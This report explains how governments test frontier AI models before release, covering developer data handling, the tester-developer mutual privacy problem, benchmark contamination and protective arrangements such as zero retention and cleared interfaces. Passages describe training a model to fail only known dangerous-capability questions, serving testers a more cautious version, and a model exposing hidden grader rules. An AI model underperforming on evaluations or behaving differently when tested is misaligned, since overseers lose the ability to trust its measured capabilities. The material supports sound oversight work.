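# How governments test AI models without the developer watching

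## Government testing and what a developer can normally see

Governments test advanced AI models to find out what they could help someone do, such as make a chemical weapon or break into a power company's network. Some of this testing happens before a model goes on sale, when only the company that built it (the developer) and a few outsiders can use it. An official might send such a model a question about a toxic compound, or one that rests on classified knowledge of how a weapon works. The question usually travels to computers that the developer owns or rents, where the developer's software decrypts it into readable text.

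A trained model consists of its weights, an enormous set of numbers, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. Most leading American developers therefore keep the weights of their best models on servers they control. Customers use the models through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and get answers back, and government testers mostly do the same.

Government testers sometimes ask for a reduced-safeguard model, in which the developer has weakened or removed the refusals and filters. The version on sale refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal tells a tester little about what the model knows. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, calls it essential for testers to have a "helpful only" version alongside the one meant for release, and to be able to switch the safety filters on and off. Because a reduced-safeguard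 model may answer dangerous requests, its answers can be as sensitive as the testers' questions.

If test questions are classified, only people with a security clearance may see them. A government can grant a clearance, after a background check, to company employees as well as officials. But an engineer who maintains a developer's ordinary servers might not have one, and might still be able to read what passes through them.

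### Who tests, and under what agreements

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until autumn 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

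CAISI borrows much of the expertise it needs from other agencies. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The founding members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. So the person who writes a test question about nuclear material may work for a different department from the person who holds the account with the developer.

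The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, belongs to the taskforce through the Defense Department. It also has its own testing role. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, told a conference in August 2026 that the NSA wanted access to every model on the market. He did not say whether any developer had yet given it an unreleased one, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

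In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests AI models. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that some of its staff came from the intelligence services and that it works with Britain's national security agencies on emerging threats. Developers take part voluntarily. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the minister responsible defended the voluntary system but would not rule out a law.

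American testing also rests on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* said these would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST disclosed that the government had renegotiated the older partnerships to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. That made five companies, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Meta had not signed by late June, when Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was still urging it to join.

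NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is one of the fuller official accounts of testing under these agreements. White House officials later told CAISI to take it down, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across the government could take part, and the agreements supported testing in classified environments. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations involved unreleased models or classified material.

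Slides that NIST (2026) prepared in March describe some of the terms on which CAISI works with developers. CAISI gets privileged access to models and shares its results confidentially with the developer so that the developer can improve its safeguards. The developer waives its terms of service, which would otherwise forbid CAISI's staff from trying to break those safeguards. The slides don't cover who may read the test questions.

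### The path of one request

OpenAI and Anthropic publish terms for how they handle business customers' traffic. These terms are a fair guide to how the companies handle a tester's question by default, though a government agreement may change any of them.

The tester's software has to log in with a key, a long secret string that identifies the account. The developer's system checks the key before doing anything else. Nobody needs to read the question for this check, but the developer's records can then show which organisation is asking and when.

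The question travels encrypted, so someone tapping the line cannot read it. Software removes the encryption at the gateway, the machine that receives outside traffic. From then on, software can read the question, and so could an engineer with enough control over that software. The gateway may belong to another company. OpenAI, for example, uses the networking company Cloudflare at this step for its American and European regional addresses, so Cloudflare's systems also handle the unencrypted text.

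The request then goes through a safety filter. This is typically a classifier, a program that scores the request for signs of misuse and may score the answer as well. For a reduced-safeguard model, the developer may turn off the part that blocks requests, but the filter can still label a request as concerning chemical weapons and store that label.

When the model runs, the processors must hold the question in usable form while they compute an answer. Nobody normally watches, but whoever administers the machines could in principle copy what is in their memory. OpenAI's service may also keep encrypted intermediate results of the calculation on the machine that did the work for up to 24 hours afterwards, so that the model doesn't have to process the same opening passage twice.

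The developer also logs the exchange. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if needed to comply with the law or prevent harm, and these may contain the question, the answer and the classifier's output. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* describes a similar default of automatic deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing the company's usage policy. Some features store more. What customers put into OpenAI's evaluation tool, for example, stays there until they delete it, so a government tester who used the tool would leave the test on OpenAI's systems.

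Encryption helps only to a limited extent here. OpenAI encrypts stored data and data in transit, and some customers can control the keys, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. This protects the text if someone steals a disk, but an ordinary server must decrypt a question before the model can answer it.

Billing requires only the account, the model used and a count of the input and output, not the text itself. OpenAI classes account, usage and billing records as "system data", separate from customers' content. Customers can choose the region where OpenAI stores their content, but this option doesn't cover system data.

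A person is most likely to read the question at the last stage, abuse review. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that everything business customers sent to its strongest models be stored for 30 days, including prompts from customers whose data it had previously agreed not to store. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that it has since relaxed the rule for some of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company introduced the rule because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt hoping one will work. By default no employee can read the stored conversations. If the automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

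This conflicts with government testing, because a tester's job includes sending hundreds of variations on a forbidden prompt. The waiver in CAISI's agreements permits this traffic but doesn't change how a classifier scores it. Unless the developer exempts the account, a human reviewer is probably more likely to see a weapons test than almost anything else on the service.

### Content, metadata and results

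A developer could learn three kinds of information along this path, and an arrangement that hides one kind may leave another visible.

The content is the questions and answers. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that the company had held the data out so that models would not have seen the questions before. But to score a model that runs on the developer's servers, a tester has to send the questions there, so the developer's machines will have processed the whole set after one full run.

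Metadata is information about the exchange, including who sent it, when, how much was sent, and to which version of the model. A developer that sees a burst of traffic from a government account shortly before a release date can tell that testing has begun, and a few very long sessions suggest that the testers are having the model carry out extended tasks on a computer rather than answer quiz questions. The line between metadata and content is also blurred. OpenAI counts the output of its classifiers as metadata derived from customers' content, and Anthropic keeps its classifier results even for customers whose text it has agreed not to store. A classifier result that names a category of misuse reveals the subject of a question even when the text is no longer stored.

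The results are the scores and the conclusions that testers draw from them. A developer does not receive these automatically, because the tester can mark the answers elsewhere. But a developer that has the questions and answers could mark them itself and get close to the official score. Marking can also reveal what a correct answer contains, because AISI has language models do much of it using rubrics that experts wrote. If the marking model also runs on a company's servers, the rubric passes through the same gateway and possibly into the same kind of log.

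Testers often want the developer to have the results, since the developer is the one who can fix a weak safeguard. AISI wanted to keep its full testing method private, and it asked for guarantees that developers would not log its tests. So it can be appropriate for a developer to know how its model scored without knowing the questions. By default, though, a developer hosting the model can see the questions but generally not the scores.

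### Where a test can run

How much of a government test a developer can see depends mainly on whose computers run the model. Officials who speak of "access" to a model may leave this unclear. Defense One pointed out that in the NSA's request, the word could mean using a service the company controls or running a version of the model inside a government environment.

If the test runs on the developer's servers, everything in the path above applies, except where the developer has promised otherwise or built a separate route. This is the easiest arrangement to set up, and the government needs little hardware for it. That matters at CAISI. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gold, in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that the unit lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies.

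When the government runs a copy of the model on its own network, it keeps the test questions, and the developer learns only what officials choose to pass on. The developer, however, has to let its weights leave its premises. It is hard to tell from the May 2026 agreements how often this has happened. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing. Testing in a classified environment also doesn't necessarily require giving the government a full copy of the weights, since a company can run a service for cleared users.

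The remaining possibility is a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor whose contents are encrypted so that even the machine's operator cannot read them. In principle, the developer can load a model and the tester can load questions without either seeing what the other supplied. CAISI has shown interest in the general idea. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 it teamed up with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. The agreement was for research and did not commit any developer to putting a model inside an enclave.

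## Why testers and developers each need secrecy from the other

Running a test on the developer's servers exposes the questions to the developer, and running it on a government network exposes the model's weights to officials. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this the mutual privacy problem, in which the tester and developer each need information that the other wants to keep secret. They argue that most earlier proposals for outside testing protected the developer's secrets but paid little attention to the tester's.

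### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues define the problem with sets. M is the model's owner (the developer) and E is the evaluator (the tester). Each party i knows a set of information, I_i, and the two parties' sets may overlap. I_i includes a private set, P_i, which that party wants to keep from the other. Each party also has a set, R_i, of what it requires from the other for the test to go ahead.

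A privacy problem exists when the tester needs something the developer wants to hide (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty) or the developer needs something the tester wants to hide (P_E ∩ R_M is not empty). The problem is mutual when both are true.

"Information" here includes facts about the model, knowledge of what the other party is doing, access to the model or a dataset, and assurances, such as an assurance to the tester that nobody recorded the questions. Some conflicts are easier to remove than they look, because there is often more than one way to give an assurance. For example, a developer may have no interest in a classified question itself, but it will want to read the test if that is the only way to check that the testers are behaving.

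### Contamination

A tester who wants to compare models over several years has to keep using the same questions. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) gives an early example, in which the institute's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023 and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. This comparison is informative only if the later models had not trained on the questions. If they had, which is called contamination, their scores would partly measure memory.

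Suppose a model can solve 40% of the tasks in a 100-task test without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 20 of them. It gets those 20 right and solves 40% of the other 80, which is 32, so it scores 52%. This assumes that the memorised tasks are about as hard as the rest. In general, a model with a true success rate p that has memorised a share m of the test scores m + (1 − m)p, which is m(1 − p) too high. The same 20 leaked tasks would add 18 points for a model that could solve 10% of the tasks, and 2 points for one that could solve 90%.

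How many times a model has to see a test before this happens depends on the kind of training. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them to near their maximum. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had learned the text of the answers and not the mathematics. The largest model had 344 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and larger models benefited more from the same number of copies.

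Far fewer copies are enough to raise test scores in fine-tuning, the shorter training that comes later. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment on a model with 7 billion weights. The model averaged 42.47% on six tests after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.27% after fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six tests. The test questions made up more than a quarter of the second training set, which probably explains why three copies raised the score so much.

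There is also direct evidence from released models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which are models not yet fine-tuned, on 20 public tests. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same tests, in order and with their answers, although none were in its input. It reproduced 96% of one well-known programming test this way, including a typo in the original. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first of the four to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked items even without having seen them before.

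American companies' models show signs of contamination too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a popular set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 rounds per task, to draw out what they remembered. All three reproduced the original programmers' fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test.

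But publishing a test doesn't always spoil it. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations on the public and private halves of one test and found almost the same ranking on both, with a correlation of about 0.97 and no sign of inflated public scores. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which measures how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Models' public scores ranged from 0.8 points below their private scores to 9.6 points above. *MCP-Atlas* treats these gaps as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of contamination, since one half may be easier.

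All of this evidence concerns tests that anyone could find online. It shows what can happen once questions are in the training data, but not how often they get there through an API. Some test makers guard against this risk anyway. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this decision to the risk of exposing questions through a developer's API. A government tester has at least as much reason for caution, because replacing leaked weapons questions would require scarce experts.

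### Tuning a model to a known test

A developer that knows what a test is like can also raise its model's score without training on any of the test questions. It can write similar questions, train the model on the expected format, or guess what the marker rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a check for this kind of tuning, in which two models attempted 89 programming tasks and then versions of them with slightly changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may have come from the changes making the tasks harder, but the results suggest that part of each original score came from familiarity with the test.

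The marking rules can be as sensitive as the questions. One task in the same study was to produce a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, with no limits given on how high or low each voice could go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four vocal ranges that the hidden marking program checked. Its output contained apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks while it was solving them normally, compared with 1 for the earlier Kimi K3.

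A developer can also exploit a known test by choosing among versions of its model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. One company tried 27 private variants there and published the best one's score.

The UK AI Safety Institute said it kept its methods confidential because of the risk of manipulation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) likewise says that hiding audit prompts can stop companies from "teaching to the test".

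In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer might prefer a low score. If it knew the questions, it could train the model to refuse or fail only those, without removing the underlying ability. The model in the example above would score 32% if it failed the 20 tasks its developer knew about, although it could still do 40% of such tasks. So a leak could make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, and the tester might not know which.

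Secrecy does make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in a test. After giving up on its first programming test, OpenAI recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that test's public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken, for example because the marking program rejected correct solutions. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Similar faults could remain in a classified test for years. Bucknall and colleagues accept that public scrutiny is valuable and suggest matching the secrecy to the subject, with more openness for tests that don't touch national security. They also suggest that an independent body could accredit testers.

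### The Volkswagen comparison

Bucknall and colleagues compare a developer that knows the test to Volkswagen, which cheated on American emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software recognised a test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, inputs that closely followed the official procedure. Bucknall and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that Volkswagen couldn't have done this so precisely without knowing the procedure in detail.

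A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers to expect additional testing. Chris Grundler, who ran its transport and air quality office, would not describe the tests, saying of the carmakers, "They don't need to know" (Cook, 2015, *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*).

However, road testing rather than secrecy first exposed the fraud. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that neither the manufacturer's own checks nor the EPA's laboratory tests had turned up a problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by measuring emissions on the road, which they could do because they had the cars and could drive them wherever they liked.

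A government tester using an API doesn't have a copy of the model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is happening and still controls the system. In principle, the developer could send requests from a government account to a more cautious version of the model than the one it plans to sell. Hiding the text of the questions wouldn't prevent this, since the account and the timing would still reveal the test. The tester would need some proof of which version was answering. The tester could repeat part of the test after release through an ordinary customer's account, but that would come too late to affect the release.

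The comparison with car emissions tests also leaves out contamination. If a developer trains a model on test questions, those questions may become useless for testing any later model. Emissions tests don't have this problem because a car does not get better at a test by taking it, so a regulator can publish the procedure and use it for decades.

### Classified facts and revealing patterns

Some test questions have to stay secret even if no model ever trains on them. For instance, to test whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in military software, the tester may have to describe the software and perhaps the flaw. Anyone at the developer who reads the question then learns those details.

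Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, each had information to keep from the other when they built a classifier to spot conversations about making nuclear weapons. The NNSA had to keep some of what it knew classified, and Anthropic had to protect its customers' conversations. So the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and Anthropic built the classifier from the list. To test it, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA examples, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Real conversations were harder to classify, and it wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East.

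This solution worked because a general description of the danger was enough to build a filter. It would be less useful to a tester checking whether a model can work out a specific classified fact, because a question may no longer test that once the sensitive part is removed.

A set of questions can also reveal sensitive information even when each question is harmless on its own. If a tester sent 40 questions about one manufacturer's water-pump controllers, a reader might guess that officials had found a flaw in the controllers. The reader might also wonder whether the government wanted to fix the flaw or exploit it.

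Intelligence agencies have long had this difficulty when searching other people's databases. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the *Security and Privacy Assurance Research (SPAR)* programme in 2011, and a poster of the same name describes the problem as a query that is "too sensitive to share". The programme funded cryptographic methods for searching a database without its owner learning the query or which records came back. The owner could still check that the search followed an agreed policy, and a search that broke the policy returned nothing. This is close to what a tester and a developer each want, although looking up records takes far less computation than running a large model.

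### What the developer hides

The weights are the developer's most valuable secret. When Bucknall and colleagues wrote, training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, and a thief with the weights could use the model without paying for its training. Governments also want the weights kept safe, because a thief could misuse the model.

Knowing how a company built its model can help a competitor even without the weights. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Companies therefore hide the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), the training methods, and the procedures that let a finished model use more computation on an answer. They also hide their training data for commercial reasons, and sometimes because it contains personal information or could expose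 them to copyright claims. Details of the safeguards are sensitive because they could help someone get around those safeguards.

Testers could use much of this. If they can see a model's internal calculations, they can search more efficiently for inputs that defeat its safeguards. If they can see the probability the model gives each possible next word, they can measure its performance with fewer repeated runs, but outsiders have used the same probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture. Some conflicts are easier to settle. Testers have to know whether they are testing the version customers will get, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a developer could give each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how it works.

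The most direct way to look for contamination is to compare the test with the training data, but neither side can do this if the developer hides the data and the tester hides the test. OpenAI recommends password-protecting tests that people post online and strictly filtering training data for canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that mark a file as test material. These measures help with files on the web, but a question that reaches a server log through an API may have lost its marker.

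### Why the developer also wants to watch

Testing agreements let officials do things that would get an ordinary customer banned. According to Bucknall and colleagues, a developer may therefore want to know during the test that the testers are staying within the agreed limits. A tester with a model with reduced safeguards and permission to attack a simulated network could also attack a real one, and the developer might get the blame.

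The developer also has to worry about the testers' security, because a thief who stole the password to a model with reduced safeguards could use it dangerously. Both concerns give the developer a reason to monitor the account, and monitoring it closely may mean reading the testers' questions. Some developers also say they could help testers get better results if they saw the tests.

Bucknall and colleagues think the developer usually gets its way, because testing is voluntary and it can refuse terms it dislikes. The tester's secrecy then often depends on the developer's promise not to keep data, which the tester may be unable to check. They warn that a badly designed legal requirement could reverse the imbalance and leave the model poorly protected.

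### One classified cyber test

Suppose a government tester wants to know whether an unreleased model can break into a control system that power companies use. The task depends on a classified flaw in the system that its manufacturer has not repaired. The tester plans to have a version of the model with reduced safeguards, running on the developer's servers, attack a simulated copy of the system.

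| Set | What it contains in this test |
|---|---|
| P_E: what the tester hides | The flaw, the task files, the marking rules, and officials' interest in this equipment |
| R_E: what the tester requires | Use of the reduced-safeguard model, proof of its version, and an assurance that nobody keeps or reads the session |
| P_M: what the developer hides | The weights, architecture, training methods and safeguard design, and the reduced-safeguard model |
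| R_M: what the developer requires | Assurances that the model attacks only the simulation and that the testers protect their account |

The developer would rather no outsider used a version of its model with reduced safeguards, but the test would be of little value without it. The developer can limit the risk by giving access to a few named people for a short time. It can also keep the model's weights private, because the tester needs only the model's output.

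Whether P_E and R_M overlap depends on how the developer gets its assurances. If it insists on reading the model's commands to make sure they reach only the simulation, it will see the ones that exploit the flaw. The session then belongs to both sets, and the problem is mutual. If the developer instead accepts a report from someone with a security clearance, the session can no longer be assumed to be in R_M. A conflict could still arise later if the developer, wanting to improve its safeguards, asked how the model had broken in, since a useful answer might describe the flaw.

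The tester could hide the session from the developer by running the model on a government network, but it would then need a copy of the weights. That would add the weights to R_E, and so to P_M ∩ R_E. The developer would probably also ask for stronger security assurances, because it could no longer end the test by closing an account.

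## Testing on the developer's servers: data promises, separate interfaces and cleared staff

A government tester can leave the model on the developer's servers and still ask for its test questions to be protected. The protection ranges from a contract that forbids the developer's staff from reading the questions to a separate interface that only people with security clearances can operate. These arrangements change what the developer stores and who may look at it. In all of them, though, the questions are readable in a machine's memory while the model processes them, so whoever administers that machine may be able to read them.

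If the classified cyber test on a power company's control system were run without any protection, the developer's logs would contain a description of the secret flaw.

### Contracts and nondisclosure agreements

The simplest protection is a written promise that the developer's staff will not read, copy or train on the tester's questions. If they do, the tester can sue or withdraw. The promise changes nothing on the servers, so the developer still has the text and all the metadata, and any engineer with access to the logs or the running machines could read the session. The tester would probably learn of a breach only if someone reported it or the questions turned up elsewhere.

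Developers' nondisclosure agreements for outside testing seem designed mainly to protect the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with private testing organisations. These treat an unreleased model's outputs, and the work testers produce with the model, as OpenAI's confidential information. Testers need OpenAI's written approval to publish. The definition of confidential information excludes anything testers can show they already had, which probably includes questions they wrote beforehand, but OpenAI doesn't explicitly promise in any of the excerpts to keep those questions secret. One excerpt also ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, though power companies use their control systems for much longer than that. Governments negotiate their own agreements, which may be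 better for the tester.

A contract is easier to enforce if it comes with records. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards that other industries use when they let auditors in. These include temporary accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each role requires, and audit trails showing who connected to a server and what they did there. Charnock and colleagues suggest these safeguards to reassure developers about outside testers. A government could ask the developer to apply the same measures to its own employees, such as by recording everyone who opens the government's logs, though the developer would still be producing that record.

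### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the developer promises not to store the requests a customer sends or the answers the model returns. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that OpenAI's staff cannot review the text and that OpenAI does not train on it unless the customer opts in. If the developer keeps the promise, an employee or thief who later searches the logs will not find the test. Contamination also becomes much less likely, because the developer has no stored questions to train on.

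OpenAI says it gave outside organisations zero data retention "where needed" when they tested early versions of its models and versions with fewer safeguards.

But the promise has gaps. OpenAI has to approve each customer, and the setting covers only some features. It excludes batch processing, in which a customer submits a large file of requests at once, and fine-tuning, which a tester might use to find out what the model can do with a little more training. A tester who used either could leave material on OpenAI's servers even with zero retention switched on. If a tester lets a long request run in the background, OpenAI stores the response on disk for about 10 minutes. When the model calls another company's tool, that company's retention policy applies. A customer can also switch the protection off for a single project, so testers should check the setting on the project they are using.

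The developer's software still inspects the traffic. For example, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, even for zero-retention customers, because the law requires it to report them. This exception is unlikely to affect a test about power stations, but it shows that automated filters run before anything is deleted.

A developer may also withdraw the promise. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for particular customers with written notice. If it does so to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. A test of hacking ability could easily look like such activity. Anthropic withdrew its promise when it introduced its 30-day storage rule. The rule covers Mythos 5, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists the US government among that model's users.

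Anthropic later made a temporary exception for some customers. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible businesses can use its Fable models for internal work with zero data retention. The exception doesn't cover the Mythos models, which only approved partners can use. A government testing agreement could contain different terms, but neither Anthropic nor the government has published one in full.

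Zero retention does not hide metadata, such as the account and the time and length of each session. CX Today suggests that customers ask whether the provider keeps telemetry (automatic reports on how a service is running) and safety signals, and which countries' authorities could access the servers. The second question matters to Britain's AISI because OpenAI lets customers store their text in the United Kingdom but does not guarantee that it will process their requests there.

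The tester can see that the setting is on, but not that the developer has stored nothing. As a partial check, the tester could put an invented fact into the test and ask later models about it. If a model knew the fact, that would be strong evidence that the developer had trained on the session. Failing to find the fact would prove little, since someone could have read the log without training on it, and a model may not remember a sentence it saw once. An independent auditor's inspection of the developer's systems would be more convincing, but the developer could change them after the auditor left.

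### A separate account or group of servers

The developer can also exempt the tester's account from human abuse review, or send the alerts to someone else. This would require little new technology, because developers already set rules for individual accounts. Anthropic sets data retention separately for each workspace within a customer's account, and OpenAI can keep approved customers' text out of its abuse logs.

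Some evidence suggests that developers allow government testers unusual settings. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that AISI turned off key cyber-safety classifiers when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. With a classifier off, a reviewer is less likely to notice the session, but the developer may still log and store unflagged text.

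Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a product in which the company's automated systems look for serious misuse and send any alert to the customer. The customer's own staff investigate it, so no Anthropic employee has to read the text. Anthropic says many customers in regulated industries wanted this because strict rules govern who may see certain records, such as privileged legal documents. A government tester has much the same problem with classified material. In the cyber test, an alert about the exploit could go to an official who already knew about the flaw.

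Anthropic planned to introduce the product in phases from autumn 2026 and has not said whether any government tester uses it. Storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption keys that the customer manages, and fully automated review are three separate options. A tester would probably want all three, because controlling the keys doesn't by itself rule out human review.

A separate group of servers would isolate the test more than a separate account would. The developer could let fewer engineers log in, and the test would never share a machine with other customers' traffic. But the metadata would reveal more, because anyone who saw that those servers were busy would know the government was testing something. The engineers who maintained the servers could also still read what was in memory.

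To check the arrangement, the tester could ask for the list of people with login rights and compare it with the login records. It could also send a harmless prompt that should trigger the classifier and see whether the alert reached the right official, though the prompt test would not show whether the alert also went to the developer.

### Encrypted logs

Attacks spread over many requests are harder to spot when a developer retains no data, so OpenAI and Anthropic have both looked for ways to keep logs that their own staff cannot read. The pressure to do so came largely from business customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which Anthropic had not yet relaxed.

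OpenAI calls its system Private Safety Processing. Either the customer keeps the log on infrastructure it controls, or OpenAI stores the log encrypted with a key the customer controls. OpenAI's software looks for patterns across related requests. When it finds one, it sends OpenAI a label with the activity's category and severity, and sends the customer the full alert. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the key and cannot see the text even after an alert. Customers can share some of the text, for example to appeal a suspension.

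OpenAI also offers another version, formerly called Eyes Off, for customers using models that it has made ineligible for zero retention. OpenAI keeps these customers' encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and its staff do not read them unless the law requires it. That exception suggests that OpenAI can decrypt the logs if it has to, so a government tester who is offered "encrypted logs" should ask who holds the key.

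If officials held the only key to the logs of the cyber test, they could make every encrypted copy unreadable by destroying the key afterwards. This is an advantage over zero retention, where the tester has to trust the developer to delete the text.

But the software that looks for misuse must be able to use the key while it runs so that it can read the log. The safety of the text then depends on that software, because an altered version could send out more than a label. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption and attestation can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that auditors can check those guarantees. Attestation is a signed report from a chip stating exactly which software is running. Tetali lists software updates among the remaining difficulties, since each update changes the program that people have agreed to trust.

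Encrypting the log also doesn't protect the text in memory while the model is answering. In the cyber test, the developer could infer from a series of "severe" hacking labels roughly when the session reached the dangerous part.

The tester can check more when the text is encrypted than under zero retention. If the government runs the service that releases the key, it can record every use of the key and investigate any it did not expect. It would not detect a copy made before the text was encrypted.

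### An interface that only cleared staff can see

A cleared-only interface gives testers a separate connection to a model, and only people with security clearances can see the traffic and records from that connection. The developer still owns the model and runs the service, but the employees who manage the gateway, repair faults and read error logs are all cleared. If the government has also approved the building and the network, the tester can lawfully send the details of the secret flaw.

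Using a separate interface and cleared staff hides the test from most of the company. Other employees might still notice that the developer had set aside servers and staff for a government customer, and the finance department would see the bill. The cleared administrators could read a request during processing, and perhaps afterwards if the interface stored it.

The government can check this arrangement better than the others because it can inspect the premises, approve the equipment and examine the login records. The penalties are also harsher, since a person who leaks classified information can go to prison, while a company that breaks a contract may have to pay damages.

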